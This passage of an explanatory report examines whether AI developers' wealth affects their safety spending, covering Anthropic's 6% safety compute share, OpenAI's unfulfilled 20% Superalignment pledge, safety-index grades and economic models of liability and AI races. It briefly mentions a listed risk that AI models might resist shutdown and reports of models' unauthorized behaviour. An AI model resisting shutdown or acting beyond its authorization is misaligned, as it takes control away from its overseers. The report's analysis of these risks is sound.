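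Dean and Larsen expect companies to exploit such choices once something depends on the reported figure, for instance by labelling capability work as safety work. They propose that each company publicly describe around 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, and they believe further checks could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing, the error could be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor figures like this one. Until those evaluators publish something, the 6% safety share is Anthropic's own unaudited estimate.

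The Reuters reporters Wang and Soni found no figure for spending on safety research in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said that the returns on them were unclear. Risk factors filled about 80 of the prospectus's 261 main pages, compared with about 38 of 277 in SpaceX's. One of the risks Anthropic listed was that its models might resist being shut down.

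### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, had those four years to work out how to do it.

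Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Some of these people said the company never settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 computing power every year, a twentieth in each of four years, or very little until the fourth year.

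In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This was looser than the promise many people had understood in 2023, because product testing and misuse filters could now count towards it. OpenAI did not publish figures to show whether it kept either version.

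OpenAI originally promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by mid-2023, so even if delivered in full, this would soon have been a small share of its total. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been 7% of the 2024 capacity and 2% of the 2025 capacity. These percentages are shares of all OpenAI's computing, including what serves customers, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% of research computing.

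The episode only weakly supports the idea that a shortage of money holds back safety work. Microsoft had agreed to a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI six months before the pledge, and Leike complained about a lack of chips, which the fast-growing ChatGPT also needed. A company in that position can pay for a safety team and still refuse it computing power that managers would rather use for something else. Fear of falling behind, and so of losing future funding, may also have shaped the managers' preferences. The public accounts contain no evidence that distinguishes these explanations.

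OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of its computing that goes to safety, though it has disclosed a good deal else about itself in 2026. It has begun to publish reports of unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models. It also released internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed as useful and as a sacrifice by the company.

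### Staff counts at the other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also do not appear to have published a safety budget or the share of compute they use for safety. They have released staff numbers, but most are old and no two use the same definition.

- Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, which works on the most extreme risks from AI, said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. It gave no headcount.
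- Microsoft said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Responsible AI is a broad label that also takes in fairness and privacy.
- Meta has for years cited some 40,000 people working on safety and security, a total that includes moderators of posts on Facebook and Instagram.
- At OpenAI, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.
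- xAI has given no usable count, and the nonprofit that publishes the AI Safety Index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

Ranking companies by these numbers would put Meta thousands of times ahead of OpenAI, but it would not measure how carefully either company tests a new model. Even an accurate count of safety staff would be hard to interpret, because a company the size of Microsoft employs more people than a start-up in nearly every department. Its safety staff would have to be large relative to its AI research staff before anyone could conclude that its wealth made it more careful, and outsiders don't know the size of either group.

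### Could the developers afford more?

In the most prominent proposal for a minimum, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors wrote in *Science* in 2024 that large technology companies and public funders should put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They noted an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities, and they did not derive it from the cost of any particular programme.

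Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of whether a lack of money limits safety spending. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The table shows how much of that would go to safety at three different shares (Anthropic's measured 6%, the 20% that OpenAI promised and the third that Bengio and his co-authors proposed). It compares each amount with Anthropic's reserves in June 2026 ($131.7 billion), its reserves six months earlier ($20.28 billion) and its cash flow for the half-year ($3.9 billion).

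| Safety share | Cost for the half-year | Share of June 2026 reserves | Share of December 2025 reserves | Share of half-year cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $0.54 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 20% | $1.79 billion | 1.4% | 8.8% | 46% |
| One third | $2.98 billion | 2.3% | 14.7% | 76% |

These costs are upper bounds for research computing, because the $8.95 billion bill also covered serving customers. If all of the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on its paying customers went to computing and was included in that bill, $6.55 billion remains. Six per cent of that is $0.39 billion, and a third is $2.18 billion.

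Anthropic could easily have afforded a third from its June reserves, which would cover the cost of $2.98 billion every half-year for about 22 years. The same spending would have been a serious expense in December 2025, when half a year of it would have used up about a seventh of the company's reserves. If a shortage of cash were limiting safety work, Anthropic's safety share should have risen noticeably in the first half of 2026, as its reserves grew more than sixfold. But Anthropic has published no earlier figure to compare with the 6%.

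Raising the share from 6% to a third would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion more in the half-year if it had bought extra computing for the purpose. Its cash flow would have fallen to around $1.5 billion, and its operating loss would have grown from $693 million to more than $3 billion. The extra spending would therefore have put pressure on margins without causing a shortage of cash, and managers would have had much worse accounts to show investors a few months before the listing.

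A fixed share of computing also costs more as total computing grows. The highest count of Anthropic's commitments implies $81 billion a year. A third of that would be about $27 billion a year, or 11% of the roughly $239 billion Anthropic had after its listing, while 6% of the $81 billion would be under $5 billion. Anthropic would presumably have far more revenue by then, but the accounts for one half-year don't establish that a third will always be cheap.

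The same kind of spending would noticeably shorten the time before OpenAI runs out of money. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including staff. If it added a third of that, $6.3 billion, to its annual costs from the start of 2027, its money would run out in early August 2028, about eight weeks sooner than the September date projected under the same assumptions. Adding 6%, or $1.1 billion a year, would make it run out about 11 days sooner. These estimates are too high to the extent that OpenAI already does this work, and too low because its research budget is growing. Losing two months would matter to a company that expects to need new investors before then, but it is unlikely to decide whether OpenAI survives.

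The hyperscalers could most easily afford it. Anthropic's hypothetical $2.98 billion is 1.1% of Alphabet's September reserves, 3.6% of Meta's, and about a sixth of what Meta may have to pay under its August settlement. The hyperscalers may do more AI research than Anthropic, in which case a third would cost them more, but they do not publish their research computing separately.

### Is cash or computing power the limit?

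All these calculations assume that a company can buy more computing whenever it chooses. But Anthropic's demand for computing exceeds its supply, so the market price is a poor guide to what safety work costs it. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar they paid, so a dollar of computing brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue on average. At that rate, the $0.54 billion in the first row of the table could have earned about $3.6 billion. The real figure is likely to be lower, since extra customers might pay less than existing ones and chips suited to research may not suit serving customers. Still, a manager with both paying customers and capability researchers waiting for computing will see safety work as much more expensive than the market price of the computing it uses.

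Over a few years, money can relieve the shortage of computing. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A lab with enough cash can therefore outbid the other users, as Anthropic and OpenAI have been doing. Epoch AI also expects the leading labs' share to rise much further within a few years. They would then bid mainly against one another for the chips that factories can make, and more money would buy them less additional computing.

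Cash thus matters most for decisions that a company makes well ahead, such as how much capacity to reserve for safety teams in 2028. It helps much less when a tester finds something alarming and wants a thousand chips the next day, because someone else in the company has to give them up. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. Since the company has more than $130 billion, its funds can only be limited in relation to what it wants to build.

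There may also be a limit on how much computing safety researchers can use well. Many of their experiments are small, and if a lab tripled their allocation overnight, much of the increase might sit idle or be wasted. Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI's team was below any such limit in 2024. Anthropic has not said whether its safety researchers ask for more computing than they receive, which would be a better sign of a constraint than the 6% figure.

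### Do richer companies get better safety grades?

Since spending figures are missing, the best available comparison across companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, began grading AI companies because competition "may reward profits over safety" (two-page summary). It hopes that public grades will create some reputational pressure for safety.

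The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, none of which is an amount of money, using public documents and a questionnaire they sent to the companies. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A panel of seven academics and advocates, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each domain and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

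The table sets the results beside each company's finances. The last column says whether the company answered the questionnaire.

| Company | Grade | Score | Financial position | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | $131.7 billion in June, no cash burn in the first half of 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Belongs to Alphabet, which held $265.1 billion in September | Yes |
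| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | $82.5 billion in September, slight cash burn | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Standalone Chinese lab | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Part of a large Chinese technology group | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Belongs to SpaceX, which raised $86 billion in June | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Grew out of its founder's hedge fund | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Standalone French lab | No |

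Wealth does not predict these grades. OpenAI, the developer most in need of new money, scored higher than Google DeepMind and far higher than Meta. Anthropic has the top grade, a C+, as it did in the previous edition in winter 2025, when it was much poorer. Meta has tens of billions of dollars in the bank but received the same F as Mistral in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. xAI fell from D to F on evidence collected up to 3 June, before the SpaceX listing, so the next edition may show whether money from the listing makes a difference.

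Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points. With seven reviewers, one reviewer raising Google DeepMind's grade by a full letter would raise its average by 0.14, so two such changes would reverse the order. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel broadly agreed or was split. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is larger and harder to dismiss.

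Rich and poor companies have also both retreated from safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Some of them cited what competitors might do, according to the Future of Life Institute. If large reserves protected a company from competitive pressure, Google and Meta should have found it easier than OpenAI to keep these commitments.

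### What else differs between the companies?

Whether a company answered the questionnaire tracks its grade more closely than any financial figure does. The five companies that answered took the top five places, and the four that did not took the bottom four. If answering were unrelated to grades, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering is also one of the 37 indicators, ten of which concern information sharing, and it lets a company describe work that outsiders would not otherwise know about, so a company that did excellent safety work without disclosing it would score badly.

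Disclosure depends partly on the law. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and it attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation. A rule that applies to every large developer in a country can raise the grades of rich and poor companies alike, and researchers who ignore it might wrongly attribute a company's improvement to its fundraising.

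A company's safeguards also depend on its products and customers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* carried a statement from Mistral to AFP that the index did not suit its way of building AI. Mistral lets users download and change its models, so it cannot watch what people do with a downloaded model or withdraw it later, whereas Anthropic can block a customer the same day. The two are therefore unlikely to run the same safeguards, for reasons unrelated to how much cash they have. A bank that buys AI for its own staff may also pay extra for reliability, unlike someone using a free chatbot.

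A company's safety spending may also depend on its founders' aims. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic with safety as a declared purpose, and Anthropic's statement of its core views warns that races between companies could lead them to deploy untrustworthy systems. DeepSeek and Meta did not start AI research for the sake of safety. Founders who care about safety hire people who share the concern, and those people can protest if the company neglects it, as Leike did at OpenAI. Such a company may do more for safety with little money than another does with a lot. Declared aims don't guarantee this, however. The list that Calvin put to Amodei included about $500 billion of computing deals and heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and one might have expected a company very concerned about safety to do less of both.

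Safety could also make companies richer. Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. If that is true, careful companies attract customers and investors and grow rich as a result. The order of events at Anthropic fits this explanation at least as well as it fits the buffer claim, since the company led the index before most of its money arrived. It also fits a third possibility, that Anthropic grew rich because its models write good computer code and its safety work had little to do with it.

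### Why can so few companies not settle the question?

Enough financial information is public to rank five of the graded companies roughly by financial slack: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI. If money had no effect on safety, all 120 possible safety rankings of these companies would be equally likely. Only five of them match the financial ranking exactly or differ from it by a swap of two neighbouring companies, so a match that close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A looser match would be too common by chance to count as evidence. The actual match is far looser, with OpenAI last on financial slack and second on safety.

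This does not show that money is irrelevant. OpenAI's founders also stated concerns about safety at the start, and the company might have scored even higher with Alphabet's reserves. Testing that would require companies that resemble OpenAI in aims, products and legal duties but have more cash. The only candidate is Anthropic, which differs from OpenAI in other ways. With five companies and at least four rival explanations (aims, products, regulation and disclosure), several explanations fit almost any pattern in the grades equally well.

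Following one company over time avoids part of the difficulty, because its founders and main product usually stay the same while its bank balance changes. Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly. Its reserves grew again with the November listing, so a researcher could compare the July share with shares from 2027. She would have to allow for the training schedule, and for any agreement between the labs to slow down, which Anthropic expects would change the numbers. Her first measurement would also come from a company that was already rich, since the six months in which Anthropic went from $20 billion to $132 billion ended two weeks before the week it measured.

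## Does economic theory predict that richer companies take more care?

Economic theory gives several reasons to expect a richer company to take somewhat more care, mainly that it has more to lose in an accident. But the predicted gap in safety spending is much smaller than the gap in wealth, and competition can remove most of the spending gap. Other theories predict that managers with plenty of cash will spend it on expansion or on driving out rivals. The theories also differ in whether "rich" refers to everything a company's owners could lose, to its cash or to its debts, so OpenAI can be rich by one measure and poor by another.

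### How limited liability weakens the incentive to be careful

Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but courts cannot normally make them pay the company's debts. If the company causes more harm than it can pay for, the victims are not compensated for the rest. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this can weaken the incentive to take precautions. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat it as $30,000 of harm, because he cannot lose more than he has. In Shavell's corporate example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. It may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

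Shavell proved that under strict liability, where an injurer pays for the harm regardless of fault, someone with very few assets takes no care. Above a certain level, care rises with assets. The relevant assets are everything the owners could lose, not just cash. OpenAI's investors must have valued the company at more than the $122 billion they put in, and a ruinous accident could wipe out their stake however little cash the company had. Limited liability is therefore more of a reason to worry about a small lab than about OpenAI.

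### A worked model of safety spending

Suppose a company spends s billion dollars on safety. The chance of an accident is p without any spending and p·exp(−ks) with it, where k measures how effective the spending is. If k = 1, each extra $1 billion cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. An accident causes harm L, but the company can lose no more than its wealth W, so it loses whichever is smaller, written min(L, W). It chooses s to minimise its expected cost:

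- Expected cost = s + p·exp(−ks)·min(L, W)

At the minimum, one more dollar of safety spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, so k·p·exp(−ks)·min(L, W) = 1. Solving for s gives the company's choice:

- s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·min(L, W)), or zero if this is negative

If k = 1, p = 0.5 and the possible harm is $100 billion, a company worth $10 billion spends $1.6 billion (ln 5) on care, and a company worth $100 billion spends $3.9 billion (ln 50). Raising the possible harm to $10,000 billion changes neither company's choice, because neither can lose more than it has. A government that counted the whole loss would want $8.5 billion (ln 5,000) spent.

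Safety work can also cost a company its place in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the common view of safety as an "alignment tax", which takes up computing power and time and so slows development. Suppose each dollar of safety work costs another d dollars in lost position. The company then pays 1 + d for every dollar of safety work, and its choice becomes:

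- s* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·min(L, W) ÷ (1 + d)), or zero if this is negative

With d = 4, the richer company's spending falls to ln 10, or $2.3 billion, and the poorer company's falls to zero. The table shows spending in billions of dollars, with the remaining chance of an accident in brackets. Competition does not change the amount of spending that is best for society, assuming that a rival gains whatever position a company loses.

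| Possible harm | Competition | Company worth $10 billion | Company worth $100 billion | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | None | 1.6 (10%) | 3.9 (1%) | 3.9 (1%) |
| $10,000 billion | None | 1.6 (10%) | 3.9 (1%) | 8.5 (0.01%) |
| $100 billion | d = 4 | 0 (50%) | 2.3 (5%) | 3.9 (1%) |
| $10,000 billion | d = 4 | 0 (50%) | 2.3 (5%) | 8.5 (0.01%) |

Wealth reduces the risk in every row, but it does not remove the incentive to race, nor does it make a company care about harm greater than its own worth. If d rose to 9, the company worth $100 billion would spend only $1.6 billion, the same as a company worth $10 billion that faced no competition.

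As long as the possible harm exceeds the company's wealth, each tenfold increase in wealth adds $2.3 billion of safety spending. Without competition, the company worth $10 billion spends 16% of its wealth on safety, the one worth $100 billion spends 3.9% and the one worth $1 trillion spends 0.6%. A rich company can therefore be much more careful than a poor one while spending a much smaller share of its wealth on safety. This is one reason to be wary of comparing companies of very different sizes by the percentage they spend.

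### Which assumptions produce these results?

Nobody has measured k for AI, and the results are sensitive to it. If safety spending were a tenth as effective (k = 0.1), the poorer company would spend nothing without competition and the richer one would spend $16.1 billion. Wealth would then matter far more than it does in the table. The smooth curve is also an assumption. If a safety programme did nothing until it reached a minimum size, a poor company might rationally skip it.

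The model also assumes that a company pays whenever it causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. If a company had a one-in-five chance of having to pay, its expected loss would fall to a fifth. This has the same effect as d = 4, so the richer company would spend $2.3 billion and the poorer one nothing, even without a race.

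The effect of wealth also depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell showed that this rule gives injurers with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful injurer escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. In the worked model without competition, if courts set reasonable care at the level of spending that is best for society, a company will spend that amount once its wealth reaches about 37% of the possible harm, or $37 billion for a harm of $100 billion.

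With competition, however, even a company rich enough to pay for all the harm would choose to be negligent if d = 4. Reasonable care of $3.9 billion would cost it $19.6 billion once lost position is included. Spending $2.3 billion instead would cost $11.5 billion on the same basis, plus an expected $5 billion in liability, for a total of $16.5 billion.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. In the worked model, safety costs money but does not reduce the wealth a company has left to lose. If it did, both companies would spend only slightly less on safety: the poorer one $1.55 billion instead of $1.61 billion, and the richer one $3.88 billion instead of $3.91 billion.

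*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* examines how, in unusual cases, being unable to pay for all the harm it might cause can even make a company too careful. Suppose a company worth $3.9 billion could cause $4 billion of harm. Spending $0.69 billion on safety would be best for society, but the company would spend $0.73 billion. It spends more because an accident would take all its remaining money anyway, so if one happens, the money it spent on safety costs it nothing. The effect occurs only if the company can pay for nearly all the harm, which is unlikely in an AI catastrophe.

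Insurance could in principle make a company pay for the full risk it creates, even if the possible harm exceeds its assets, because the insurer would set the premium to match. But Shavell found that injurers with few assets won't buy it voluntarily. If a company worth $100 billion insured itself against $10 trillion of harm, 99% of its premium would cover losses it would never otherwise bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) extends the point to large AI companies and concludes that governments would have to make insurance compulsory. Legislators could also require a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) analysed alongside compulsory insurance. That would keep the poorest developers out of the market, but no company has enough assets to cover the largest harms.

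### Cash, debt and reputation

A company can have a great deal to lose and still be short of cash. Lenders and investors then charge it more for money, which most reduces the value of projects with distant returns. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion now and is expected to prevent $1.5 billion of losses in five years. For a company that can raise money at 5% a year, those savings are worth $1.18 billion today, so the programme is worth funding. For a company that must pay 15%, they are worth only $0.75 billion, so it will reject the programme. A product that also cost $1 billion but returned $1.5 billion after one year would be worth funding at either rate. Expensive financing can therefore lead a company to reject safety work even when its managers care about safety as much as those at a richer company.

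A shortage of cash enters the worked model in the same place as competition. If a $100 billion company values a dollar in the bank at five dollars because it puts off a desperate funding round, the company will spend $2.3 billion on safety instead of $3.9 billion. This is the closest the model comes to the buffer claim. It also fits OpenAI, which depends on new money, better than the limited liability argument does.

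Debt can have a similar effect, which economists call debt overhang. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a working paper for a well-known 1977 article, Myers (1976) considered a company whose shareholders must decide whether to fund a new investment. The investment costs I and creates an asset worth V, but the company already owes its lenders P. Because the lenders are paid first, shareholders gain only if V is greater than I + P, whereas without the debt they would gain whenever V was greater than I. If I is $2 billion, V is $5 billion and P is $4 billion, the investment would create $3 billion of value, but shareholders would refuse it because they would put in $2 billion and get back only $1 billion.

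Myers meant his argument to apply to maintenance, research and staff training as well as to new factories. Safety work resembles maintenance because it preserves the value of a business, and if the business is likely to fail, much of that value will go to its lenders. Myers doubted that lenders could prevent the problem by contract, because outsiders can rarely observe what an investment is worth and a clause telling managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions" would be of little use.

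The argument applies only if there is a real risk that the company will not pay its debts, so it hardly applies to Alphabet. OpenAI had no debt in March 2026, and Anthropic's notes were small compared with its reserves. But take-or-pay contracts could have a similar effect if revenue fell, because cloud providers, like lenders, have a claim on the company's money whether or not it invests in anything else.

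Reputation gives companies a reason to be careful even where the law is weak. A developer that sells an unsafe model may lose its customers, but only a company that expects to stay in business will worry about that. Suppose a company can save $1 billion by skimping on tests and will lose $2 billion in sales next year when customers find out. If it has a 90% chance of surviving until then, it expects to lose $1.8 billion and does the tests. If that chance is 40%, it expects to lose $0.8 billion and skimps.

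*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed that debt can make a company's promises of high quality less credible, but may make them more credible if the company's assets would sell for a lot in liquidation. This may be because owners without debt could cheat their customers, close the company and keep the money from selling its assets, whereas owners with debt would have to give that money to the lenders. The first result seems to fit OpenAI better, because it owns little equipment to sell, whereas the hyperscalers own buildings and chips that other companies would buy.

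Reputation protects customers better than it protects other people. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on a developer's AI bear costs when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those customers generally raises the developer's safety investment, so competition does not necessarily lead to less safety. A developer has no such commercial reason to prevent harm to other people unless its customers will pay to prevent it.

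### Why might money make a company less careful?

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers with spare cash tend to expand their companies beyond the most profitable size, because growth gives them more power, higher pay and more promotions to hand out. A company that pays for projects with its own cash also avoids the scrutiny of lenders and investors. Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do, to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth its cost.

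His main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which left the companies with large amounts of cash, while falling consumption meant that the industry needed to shrink. Managers kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimates of the return ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought unrelated businesses, such as a retailer (Mobil) and an office-equipment maker (Exxon).

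Whether this applies to the hyperscalers depends on how likely their data centres are to earn back their cost. If the data centres will pay off, the companies that burned cash in the autumn of 2026 had no free cash flow in Jensen's sense. Jensen thought the problem less important for fast-growing companies with very profitable projects, which must regularly raise money from investors and answer their questions. If the data centres will not pay off, the hyperscalers are repeating the oil companies' mistake on a larger scale. Managers who want growth for its own sake would resist delaying a model, however much cash they had.

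Jensen wanted to remove slack through more debt and larger payouts, but slack can also pay for safety research. Whether a company spends additional slack on safety or data centres may therefore depend on whether its managers value safety or size.

A rich company can also use its money against poorer rivals. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) model investors who cannot fully control a company's managers and so threaten to stop funding it if results are poor. The threat motivates the managers, but it also gives rivals a reason to make the results poor, for instance by cutting prices. Investors can deter this by promising more patient funding, but that weakens the discipline on managers. In an AI race, one company's reserves could therefore protect its own safety work while putting more pressure on a rival's.

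The worked model can show how this might affect the whole industry. Suppose two companies are each worth $100 billion and face d = 4. Each spends $2.3 billion and has a 5% chance of an accident, so if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.8%. Now one company gains large reserves and starts a price war. Its d falls to 1 and its rival's rises to 9. The richer company now spends $3.2 billion and has a 2% risk, while its rival spends $1.6 billion and has a 10% risk. Total safety spending has risen from $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, but the chance of at least one accident has also risen, to 11.8%. If the rival's d had risen only to 6, that chance would have fallen to 8.9%. The result depends on how much the price war harms the poorer company, so a study of the richer company alone could miss most of the effect.

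Economists do not agree on whether financial weakness makes companies compete harder. Brander and Lewis argue in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* that limited liability can make indebted companies more aggressive competitors, because shareholders keep the gains from a risky move while lenders bear part of the losses. Povel and Raith (2004) list two later models with the same result, two in which companies become less aggressive and one in which either can happen. A lab in financial trouble might therefore gamble on releasing an AI model early, or pull back from competing to save money.

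Too much slack might also lower the quality of safety work. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, proposed that spare resources encourage experiments but make companies less disciplined about ending bad ones, so innovation first rises with slack and then falls. They examined this idea using data on 264 departments of two multinational companies. If safety research follows the same pattern, a very rich developer could fund many projects that do little to reduce risk. However, *An empirical analysis of the curvilinear relationship between slack and firm performance*, a study of US companies, found that the turning points lay mostly outside the range of slack that companies actually had, though it looked at profits and sales growth rather than research.

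### What do AI race models predict?

The worked model takes d as given, while race models explain where the pressure comes from. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

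How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know, with 1 as the maximum:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give a disaster risk of 0% when no team knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows all of them. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. Knowledge increases the danger because a team has more reason to take less care if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

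The model does not include budgets, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets a team's capability as how fast it could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. On that reading, the effect of money depends on what teams know about capabilities. When teams know only their own, a richer team chooses a higher level of safety. For example, with two teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and one with 1.5 chooses 0.75.

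When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on how far it is ahead of the other team. If the two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.7, the leader's safety is 0.8. If investors then raise the weaker team to 1.4, the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 90%, even though the teams have more money between them. Giving the same money to the leader would have made the race safer.

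Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark results for their models, which brings the race closer to the case in which capabilities are public, although they can keep their newest models secret. In this model, Anthropic's listing would therefore make the race safer if it widened the leader's advantage, and more dangerous if it helped a follower catch up.

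There is some experimental evidence that position affects risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The race was imaginary, so the result is only indirect evidence about company managers, who have shareholders and lawyers to consider. The experiment also varied position rather than money, and a rich company can be behind in a race.

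Other models are more explicit about what safety costs. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that follows safety procedures pays for them and also moves more slowly than one that ignores them. The expense and the delay correspond to the dollar of spending and the d dollars of lost position in the worked model. Reserves help a company cover both, but they remove the delay only if the company can buy extra speed.

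Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without being forced to. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is a company's top speed. Once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, and α − β is the rate at which both companies' profits grow when they race together. Two equal companies that have just reached the safety threshold do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing forever if:

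- effective yearly disaster hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that companies give up by slowing down. If racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, they give up 5% a year, so slowing down pays once the hazard reaches about 5% a year. One company might still gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that both racing and slowing down can be stable at intermediate levels of risk.

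They also find that companies that put more weight on the future are more likely to slow down. A shortage of money should therefore make racing more likely if it makes managers focus on the next funding round. But in their model, development has no direct cost and a company that pauses keeps earning money from its existing capabilities, so the model doesn't cover labs that burn cash while they wait, which are in a harder position.

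Some recent models do include resources or capital costs. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who show that when an industry's fixed resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes to speed. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), owners divide their money between immediate consumption and installing AI capacity, which becomes more expensive as they install more. They treat the risk that all companies create together as beyond their control. Richer owners would give up less by installing more capacity, so in this setting extra money could increase the amount of risky AI without making any of it safer.

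## What happened to safety in other industries when money was short or plentiful?

Airlines, factories and chemical plants have recorded their accidents and emissions for decades, so researchers can check whether safety suffered when money ran short. In most studies it did. When a company's finances worsened markedly, accidents, injuries or pollution were typically 5% to 15% higher. But injuries rose by about as much at companies straining to reach a profit target, which may not be short of money, and a boom made metal mining more dangerous.

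### Airline profits and accidents

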